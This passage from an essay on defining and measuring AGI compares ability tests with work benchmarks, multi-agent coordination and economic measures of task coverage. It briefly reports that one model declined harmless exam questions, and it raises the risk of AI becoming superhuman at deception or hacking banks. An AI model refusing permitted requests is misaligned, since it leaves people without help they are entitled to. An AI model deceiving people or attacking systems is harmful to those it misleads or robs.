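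Under a definition based on task coverage, art history counts for a different reason. Museums, auction houses and universities pay people who know it. Art history is unrelated to fixing Java code, but like almost all subjects, it is related to some paid work. A system that covered most paid work would therefore need a great deal of such knowledge, though no single model would have to hold it all. The system could consist of many specialist models, or of a small reasoning model that looks things up in a very good library.

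Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to search as a workaround is strong for private experience, because a model cannot find what its user decided last Tuesday in a public database. The objection is much weaker for contrapposto, which many library books explain. A museum lets its curators look things up to write accurate catalogue entries, and it could apply the same standard to a machine, as long as the machine had enough knowledge to look in the right place.

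## Do tests of human abilities predict performance in paid work?

A firm can screen bookkeepers with an arithmetic test because people who do well on it tend to keep better books. If tests of human abilities predicted machines' work in the same way, it would hardly matter whether AGI meant a full set of mental abilities or coverage of most paid work, because a system that met one definition would soon meet the other.

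Three results from 2025 suggest that there is no simple relationship between scores on tests of human abilities and performance in paid work. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on tests based on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of mental abilities. On GDPval, a test of office tasks, the best model matched or beat professionals 47.6 per cent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, the best AI agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time.

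### GDPval's blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used economic statistics to choose the occupations in its test. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the occupation's tasks were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

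Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into test tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. The first results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

Experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of cases. The grading was not perfectly blind, since Grok's work sometimes included its name. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

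GPT-5 was the most accurate model at following instructions and calculating, but Claude produced better-looking documents and came first overall. An exam that gave marks only for correct answers might well have put GPT-5 ahead. Many of GPT-5's losses had little to do with intelligence. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to inspect its work before submitting it. Those instructions, with some changes to the software around the model, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

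### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. (Hendrycks is a senior author of this paper too.) The projects include game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the freelancer's input files and the finished work. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and their median price was $200.

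Trained evaluators compared the AI's version with the freelancer's and decided whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six.

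That percentage counts every project equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. The index also reports the dollar value of the completed projects, which is task coverage weighted by pay. Its "autoflation" measure is the percentage saved by using AI, after subtracting the AI's own cost. Suppose a client needs a $200 logo and an $800 animation, and an AI can make only the logo, for $5. The client's bill falls from $1,000 to $805, so autoflation is 19.5 per cent.

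### Why the two results were so far apart

Both figures come from models that are more than a year old, so neither shows what current models can do. The gap between the figures is still informative because both tests used models of the same generation.

Longer projects give a model more chances to go wrong, but length cannot be the whole explanation for the low completion rate on freelance projects. Suppose a model that succeeds on 47.6 per cent of seven-hour tasks faces the same risk of failure in every further seven hours. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the model would complete at least about 30 per cent of those. That alone would be 15 per cent of all the projects, six times what the best agent managed. Using the average length of 29 hours instead gives about 5 per cent, which is not far from the actual result, but a few very long projects pull up that average.

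Supplied context doesn't easily explain the difference between the two tests' results, because both tests gave the model enough information to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything the model needed into the request, and found that models did worse when the request omitted some of it. The freelance projects also came with enough information to finish them, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required talking to people. Neither test therefore measures whether a model can find out what the client wants, which is a large part of many jobs. The freelance briefs may still leave more to the worker's judgment than a request that an expert wrote for a test.

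The standards for success differ more. A model gets credit on GDPval whenever a grader prefers its work or calls a draw, even if neither version was fit to send to a client. On the Remote Labor Index, the model's work must match the freelancer's and be good enough for a client to accept, so one corrupted file can make an otherwise excellent project fail. The index's evaluators also knew which version was made by a human, which may have made some of them harsher.

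The kind of work tested is probably the biggest reason the results differ, though neither team isolated its effect. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, and models were already good at those. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance work, which includes much more design, audio and video. Both are fair tests of paid work, but in late 2025 people could have cited GDPval to argue that AI was close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it wasn't.

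### Astra's scores at launch

By September 2026 models were far more capable, but their scores still varied widely between tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, compares the new model with several rivals. The table includes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; and OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. OpenAI also lists Agents' Last Exam under computer use, and lists AutomationBench under professional work.

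| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.7% | – | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 48.7% | – |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 17.4% | 31.4% |

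Astra's scores of 97.6 per cent in mathematics and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench do not by themselves show that it was better at mathematics than at office work. Each test's designers chose how hard to make it, and the announcement gives no score for a competent office worker. Astra would be almost equal to a worker who scored 45 per cent on AutomationBench, but far behind one who scored 95 per cent. The OSWorld figure also includes credit for partly finished tasks. A model that filled in nine of the ten boxes on a form might earn most of the marks, but whoever received the form would still send it back.

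Comparing models on the same test avoids this difficulty. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest mathematics score of the five, almost ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it beat Sol on OSWorld, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. An employer who used the mathematics scores to choose between the two for clerical work would have picked Sol, which did worse on all three of those tests. Claude Fable 5 tied for second in mathematics but came last on AutomationBench.

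The science questions are even less useful to that employer, because all five models scored between 92.6 and 96.0 per cent on them, while their AutomationBench scores ranged from 17.4 to 41.4 per cent. When every model gets nearly full marks on a test, the small differences between them cannot predict large differences elsewhere.

Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and Astra came first on every test in the table. A model's performance can also vary between kinds of paid work, so a good result in one is an uncertain guide to another. OpenAI also lists under professional work a test of computer-aided design, on which Astra scored 95.9 per cent, and an internal set of data science tasks, on which it scored 40.9 per cent.

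### Right once and right every time

Researchers have tested the latest models on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family share a task but differ in names, wording or layout.

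Researchers asked each model every question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often it would be right on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but would get all 16 answers right only 86 per cent of the time on average.

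| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If its mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 99 per cent of the time would manage this only 85 per cent of the time, and one that was right 95 per cent of the time would manage it 44 per cent of the time. This is why Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points over 16. Opus also trailed partly because it declined to answer a few harmless questions, which counted as failures.

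These results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. On the 136 original questions in the final set, the human testers were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than any model in the table, but they had no calculators. They also answered each question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so models make such mistakes less often in everyday use than on the exam.

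People and models were weak at different types of question, which matters more for predicting performance at work. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Kelly and colleagues warn that the two groups' scores come from somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

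An employer who gives a job applicant a logic test does not also check that she can count mugs, because experience with people makes it safe to assume she can. The same assumption would be a mistake with these models, because 73 per cent of their wrong answers came from misreading an image. More time to reason did little to help with this. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, its 16-out-of-16 score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only three on visual ones.

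A mark of 97 per cent is excellent in an exam, but the same accuracy may save little work in a job. Suppose a warehouse has a model count the parts on 500 shelves each night from photographs, and the model is right 97 per cent of the time. Fifteen counts will be wrong, many of them by just one, so they will look plausible. To find them, somebody has to recount all 500 shelves, which is the work the model was meant to save. At 99 per cent accuracy, only five counts will be wrong, but finding them still takes 500 recounts. Most of the saving comes only when mistakes are rare or harmless enough that the manager can stop checking.

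Mistakes also build up over the steps of a job. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each one right 98 per cent of the time will finish the job correctly about two-thirds of the time. A person with the same error rate might notice on step 12 that step 4 looked odd, and go back to fix it. Separate test questions don't measure this ability to catch earlier mistakes, which makes an ordinary error rate tolerable in many jobs.

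If an employer could predict which questions a model will fail, it could give those questions to a person. GPT-6.2 Astra usually failed the same few questions every time. As a result, it got 16 in a row right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent if its mistakes had fallen at random. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, so the employer would have to find each question the model fails individually.

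Having a second model check the first would catch only some errors, because models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though the models mostly answered the other three correctly.

### Whether one general factor explains the scores

Short tests can predict how people will perform partly because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists describe with a general factor. If one factor also explained most of the differences between AI models, an evaluator could measure it with a few cheap tests and predict a model's other abilities, including its performance at work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many AI abilities improved together as training increased, which give some reason to expect such a factor.

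The forum essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* goes further and claims that AI models can be "pretty linearly ordered in their capabilities". On this view, the leading companies' models are best at nearly everything, and specialised models hardly exist.

Humanity's First Exam partly supports this claim. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four of the exam's broad categories, and the lowest-ranked model came last in three of them. The models in the middle ranked less consistently. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both did badly on vision, scoring 30.5 and 29.2 per cent under the 16-answer rule, but on reasoning and language Fable scored 81.5 per cent and Gemini 48.5. Their similar vision scores would not have predicted this 33-point gap.

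Combining several tests into one score does not solve the problem either. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's launch table, and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2. But Astra scored ten points higher than Fable on AutomationBench.

Both patterns can be real, because scores rise together over time. Children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, but among nine-year-olds, shoe size doesn't predict vocabulary. Release date matters for AI models in the same way, so a factor analysis that mixed models from 2023 and 2026 would find a strong general factor even if the abilities had nothing in common except that they improved over time.

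With a general factor of this kind, a forecaster can reasonably expect next year's models to be better than this year's at both mathematics and office work. The factor is much less useful to an employer choosing between two current models, or to anyone who wants to know whether a system with a given profile can already do a given job. For those purposes, researchers would need to score many models of about the same age on both ability tests and work tests, then check whether the ability scores predicted the work scores of models left out of the analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores for only two models, so nobody can yet run that check on their list.

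### What tests of single agents miss

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's First Exam all measure what one AI system can do by itself. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), published by Google DeepMind's institute in October, argues that these tests miss what will matter most. Alex Imas directs DeepMind's research on the economics of AGI, and Shane Legg proposed the "minimal AGI" standard. In a summary of the work, Imas calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object" because the economy consists of organisations that compete with one another.

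The essay distinguishes competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, from coordination, the ability of agents to work together. Imas and his co-authors set a threshold for each and argue that the visible transformation of the economy may depend on coordination, which most benchmarks do not measure.

The working paper *Organizing Intelligence* starts with a study of human teams. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, the researchers tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs.

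The weak link between fields is surprising, since people's scores on different tests usually correlate. A sample of 100 is small, and scores on tests of culture and economics depend heavily on what a person has studied. But the argument about teams requires only that people's strengths differ somewhat. A firm can pair a programmer who writes badly with a writer who cannot program. Copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, so adding more copies increases the firm's capacity without making up for those weaknesses.

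The paper models an economy of 14 people. Six programmers score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the opposite scores. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at getting others to work together. The paper then adds AI that matches the average person, and later AI that is better than every specialist at individual skills but no better at coordinating.

| | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
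|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI at the human average | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than every specialist | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When the average AI becomes available, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent. A specialist's skill was valuable because it was scarce, and anyone can now rent more of it for the price of computing. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

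In the last row, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, though any test of individual skills would have placed them at the bottom. This only illustrates how such tests could mislead. The researchers assumed that coordinators had an ability the AI lacked, so we would expect that ability to become relatively valuable. Whether real managers are in that position depends on how well AI agents can coordinate.

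The evidence 新智元 reports from the paper suggests that AI agents so far work together badly. Teams of agents failed 41 to 87 per cent of tasks on common workflow benchmarks, often because they lost information when one agent handed work to another. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, adding agents cut performance by 39 to 70 per cent.

The paper also estimates how a team's output grows with its size, treating output as proportional to the number of agents raised to some power. With a power of 1, 100 agents would produce 100 times as much as one. The paper's estimates for real AI teams are between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents would produce only about 9 to 23 times as much as one. If the power were above 1, each new agent would make the others more productive, and the largest firm would have an advantage over every other firm. Imas and his co-authors call the limit that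 now prevents this the "Coasian ceiling", after the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why the whole economy is not one big firm.

Crossing that limit could change the economy abruptly. Firms replaced their human specialists a few at a time when the researchers gradually raised the AI's skill and held coordination fixed. When the researchers raised coordination and held skill fixed, firms replaced all 12 specialists at once after a critical point. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* likewise summarises the argument as saying that competence brings gradual change and coordination may bring sudden change.

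Arvind Narayanan, who had already argued with Kapoor that AGI is not a milestone, disagrees about sudden change, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work. His position is closer to Imas's than it looks, because Imas describes economic transformation as an equilibrium outcome, meaning the state an economy settles into once firms have finished adjusting. A small rise in coordination could change that final state completely and still take 20 years to have its full effect, because firms must win customers, sign leases and satisfy regulators. The model therefore supports the existence of a threshold better than any claim about how quickly change will happen.

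Another difficulty is that a model's ability to coordinate may depend partly on the rules of the group it works in. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. It suggests that better rules for groups could make AI more capable, as stronger models do. If so, the same model might coordinate better under some rules than others, much as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around it. An evaluator would then have to test how the group is organised as well as the model.

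Neither kind of AGI definition currently measures whether separate pieces of work fit together. Lists of mental abilities may include understanding other people, but they describe one mind at a time. Task coverage counts each task separately, so a group of agents could cover every task in a firm and still fail to run it. For example, one agent might promise a client delivery on Tuesday while another schedules the work for Friday. Even good checks on each part can miss problems with the whole. EconoTimes reports that Ethan Mollick, who used Claude Fable 5.2 on several projects, found that its critics, fact-checkers and judges caught errors and proposed corrections, but he had to decide for himself whether the finished work was too long, repetitive or dull.

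People used to ask whether an AI could pass the bar exam. Sol Messing, who works on evaluation at Google DeepMind, thinks they should now ask whether it could open its own law firm, according to 新智元's report. An evaluator could test this by giving a team of agents a small firm's caseload for several months, including clients who change their minds, and counting the missed deadlines and contradictory letters.

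## Is economic value a stable measure?

The work that people pay for keeps changing, partly because machines take some of it over. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now do most of what they did. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that farmers once threshed grain by hand, but a single combine harvester now replaces dozens of workers. Measured against the jobs of 1800, machines passed 50 per cent task coverage long ago, yet nobody considers those machines AGI.

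OpenAI's Charter might exclude tractors because it specifies "highly autonomous systems" and most tractors need a driver. But a fleet of self-driving machines that ran whole farms without help would outperform people at most of the paid work of 1800, even if it couldn't write a letter. A list of jobs that old is the wrong test. The Charter gives no year, but it presumably refers to present-day work. Updating the list creates a different problem, because prices change as well as jobs.

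### When the price of covered work falls

Suppose people spend $100 on work in a base year, $70 of it on tasks AI can do. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of those tasks by 90 per cent, and people keep buying the same amount of everything. The tasks AI can do are now worth $7, and the rest are worth $30. Coverage at current prices has fallen from 70 per cent to about 19 per cent (7/37), although AI can do the same tasks as before. If AGI meant covering most work by value at current prices, this AI would have stopped being AGI when the price had fallen by a little over 57 per cent.

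Coverage at current prices can fall even as AI improves. Suppose AI learns tasks that were worth $10 in the base year, bringing the base-year value of everything it can do to $80. If the price of all those tasks then falls by 95 per cent, they are worth $4. The tasks AI can't do are worth $20, so coverage is 17 per cent.

In reality, people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a standard formula for this. If the price of the covered tasks falls to a fraction *p* of its old level relative to everything else, coverage at current prices in the example becomes

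70*p*^(1−σ) / (70*p*^(1−σ) + 30)

Here σ measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. If σ is 0, they don't switch, and after a 90 per cent price cut coverage falls to the 19 per cent above. If σ is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, they buy about three times as much of the cheaper work relative to the rest, and coverage falls to 42 per cent. If σ is 1, the extra purchases exactly make up for the lower price, and coverage stays at 70 per cent. If σ is above 1, coverage rises. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so economists can't be sure whether coverage would rise or fall.

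When a technology's price falls, spending on it can understate how widely it is used. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows that computers' share of American output stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent from 1985 to 2025. Computers spread to almost every workplace in that time, but their prices fell so fast that spending on them hardly grew as a share of the economy. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* adds that households spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers and software.

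*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI will have a similar effect on any work whose results are easy to measure. Competition would push the price of that work down towards the cost of computing, while pay for work that is hard to automate would rise. A measure that weights tasks by wages would then increasingly favour whatever AI could not yet do.

### A fixed base year and the work it leaves out

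The usual reply is to fix the base year. If evaluators keep the original prices, the AI in the example scores 70 per cent before and after the price cut, and 80 per cent once it learns the extra tasks. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures AI progress this way, as the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Aguilera Briones notes that the Charter has no such rule for interpreting its list of jobs over time. He contrasts it with a threshold from forecasting research, which requires that AI could automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025.

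A fixed base year leaves out new kinds of work. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. A machine that could do every job from 1940 and none of the newer ones would score 100 per cent on a 1940 list, but it could do only 40 per cent of the jobs people held in 2018.

A list of tasks would last longer if it described them more broadly. Jones and Tonetti treat "till the soil" as one task that people have done by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, so new technology changes only how the task is done. This suits farming, but they admit that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist, and they adopt the approach mainly because it keeps their model simple. Broad descriptions are also harder to test, because "keep the accounts" might mean adding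 up a ledger or explaining a multinational's tax affairs to an auditor.

A better solution is to keep the old list and draw up a new one every few years, with its own prices. If AI covered 90 per cent of the 2026 list and 60 per cent of a 2031 list, the gap would show that it was worse at new work. Good records would also help later researchers. Without them, Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks American industries had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

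New jobs also help explain why a tractor is not AGI. When offices bought spreadsheet software, clerks who had kept paper ledgers learned to use it. A generally intelligent machine should likewise be able to learn jobs that did not exist when its developers trained it, and a tractor cannot. An evaluator could test for this ability by trying the machine on the newest occupations first.

### Restrepo's bottleneck and supplementary work

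A list of tasks and prices does not show which tasks the economy needs in order to grow. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies this question in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as knowing how to use computing power to do all economically valuable work, however much computing each kind takes. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if indefinite economic growth would either require people or machines to do ever more of it or raise its value without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without its price soaring. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, and he suspects academic economics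 belongs with them. He offers all these examples only as illustrations, because what counts as a bottleneck depends on what people want in the future.

Restrepo proves that if AGI exists and computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced food while machines produced ever more of everything else. Food would become so scarce relative to other goods that moving some computing into farming would be profitable. There is no such pressure to automate supplementary work, and some of it may stay with people permanently.

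Suppose replacing an hour of a potter's work takes computing that could otherwise produce goods worth $60. If the potter earns $25 an hour, nobody will replace her. If her wage rose above $60, somebody would, so she can keep her job but can never earn more than $60 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of total income therefore falls towards zero. Their combined wages are still at least as high as before AGI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources.

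Full task coverage is therefore compatible with many people still having jobs. Some potters might always have work, even after AGI arrives by this definition. But Restrepo's definition is very lenient about how much computing a task takes, since it would count pottery as covered even if one bowl used a data centre's output for a year. Davidson's definition is stricter and would exclude pottery in that case. He counts a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

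Current prices can be a very misleading measure in the long run. If the only task AI cannot do is a bottleneck, that task becomes more valuable as everything else becomes abundant, and coverage at current prices can fall towards zero. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", because they limit total output even when the supply of everything else is infinite. Once AI can do that task too, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing, and coverage at current prices rises towards 100 per cent.

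### Work that people want from people

Some customers might refuse to buy certain services from a machine, however good it was, but Restrepo doubts that many would. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best available medical AI because it lacked "the human touch". He concludes that enough computing could make up for whatever the machine lacked, so this work is expensive but not impossible to automate.

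The argument is convincing for medicine, where parents mainly want their child to get better. It works less well when customers specifically want a person to do the work. A chess program can beat any grandmaster, but people who buy tickets to a world championship want to see two humans compete under pressure, and more computing power would not make the program human. Jones expects that as people grow richer, they may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as music and sport. Restrepo himself thinks that humans may continue to do live performance and hospitality work.

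A definition of AGI should not count a buyer's preference for human workers against the machine. If a diner sends back a good meal after learning that a robot cooked it, that doesn't show the robot needs to cook better. Evaluators can often separate this preference from the quality of the work by hiding who did it, as OpenAI tried to do with the reports and spreadsheets in GDPval. When the buyer wants a human by definition, as at the chess championship, evaluators should leave the task off their list and publish how much pay they have left out.

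### From ability to use, and from use to output

Official statistics on how many businesses use AI are an uncertain guide to what AI can do, partly because the figure depends on the survey question. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 per cent (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then widened its question to cover AI use "in any business function", and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. On this broader question, it had reached 25.0 per cent by December 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

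Figures for firms' use of AI depend on the counting method as much as figures for task coverage do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. More than half of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

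Adoption rates don't measure task coverage. A shop that asks a chatbot for one slogan counts as a user, just like an insurer that processes every claim with AI. Low use also doesn't show that AI can't do the work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 per cent of businesses in the information sector used AI in spring 2026, compared with around 14 per cent in retail. Shops and publishers both keep accounts and answer customers' emails, so habits, costs and staff probably explain much of the difference.

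Ability and output can differ even among people who have adopted AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when such tools were less common. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work unattended.

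| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, especially reviewing it. Suppose a release takes 50 hours to write and 50 to review. If AI made the writing instant and left the review unchanged, the same developers could produce at most twice as many releases.

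All these developers were using the tools, so slow adoption cannot explain this gap. Some of the gap probably reflects the limits of what AI could do. Review would take less human time if AI wrote code that nobody needed to check, or checked code as reliably as an experienced colleague. An evaluator would miss these limits by counting "programming" as one covered task instead of listing writing and reviewing separately.

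Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so it may miss some of the gains.

Spending on AI is also an unreliable measure of how much work AI can do. In 2023, Davidson took estimates that the AI market was worth between $10 billion and $100 billion as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, though he recognised that AI's effect on the economy might exceed its sales. The error could be large, since a company that did half the world's office work for almost nothing would have very small sales. Testing AI on the tasks themselves is slower but avoids this error.

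### Care, harm and other things without a price

Even a careful measure of paid work leaves out some abilities that matter. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI's use in the household, because GDP largely excludes household work. An AI that helped millions of people care for elderly parents might count for very little in their model.

Leaving out unpaid care affects the weights given to abilities more than the list of abilities itself. Most unpaid care has a paid counterpart, since nurseries pay people to calm crying toddlers and care homes pay people to help residents wash. A machine that could do all the paid versions could presumably do most of the unpaid ones. But the weights ignore all the hours that families spend on this work. Evaluators could correct them by valuing an hour of unpaid care at a care worker's wage, though this would still leave out whatever a daughter's visit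 means to her father beyond the help she gives him.

Aguilera Briones objects more generally that economic value "is not a cognitive property". A machine may replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and it may match human thinking on tasks that nobody pays for. This is a good reason not to present task coverage as a measure of intelligence.

The power to do harm is a more serious omission. Banks pay a small number of security specialists to break into their computers and report the weaknesses. If those specialists earned 0.1 per cent of all wages, an AI that learned to do their job would add only 0.1 percentage points to its coverage, even if it could also use that skill to rob the banks. Jones (2026), in the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers sooner. Rapid growth requires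 AI to do nearly every task in a chain, while an attacker has to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Davidson says his task-coverage framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. He thinks it plausible that these abilities will develop alongside the ones he can forecast. That may be true on average, but an AI with uneven abilities could be superhuman at deception long before AI could do most paid work.

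A definition based on human-likeness accounts for care somewhat better than one based on paid work, because a cognitive profile gives weight to remembering people and understanding their feelings whether or not anyone is paid to do so. But Hendrycks and colleagues' list does not test whether a machine can lift a frail person out of a bath or stay patient with them for six months.

A cognitive profile has a different weakness as a measure of potential harm, because it gives full marks for matching a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults could not break into a bank's network, so a machine that could do so in minutes might score no higher than one that could not. DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people measures performance further above the average, but it would give the same rating to a machine slightly better than everyone in the sample and one a thousand times better.

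The Turing test directly measures one dangerous ability, passing for a human. A fraudster who phones a pensioner pretending to be her grandson needs this ability, so a high win rate against careful judges would be a good reason to worry about such fraud. The test would not detect the danger of a machine that designed viruses but whose writing was obviously not human.

In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants wanted to assess such dangers without relying on benchmark-driven definitions. They would ask whether AI can automate much of research and development, work unsupervised for long periods, or affect military and strategic outcomes. Similarly, a regulator worried that AI could rob banks could test one on an isolated copy of a bank's network and see how far it got. The regulator would not need to know what share of the economy's work the AI could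 do, or whether it could pass for a person.

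## How the definition changes the forecast

In October 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for every occupation by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so 69 years of technical progress seem unlikely to separate them.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The dates come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The 2,778 respondents had all published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal the year before. They answered less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so their answers are now dated.

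The survey asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

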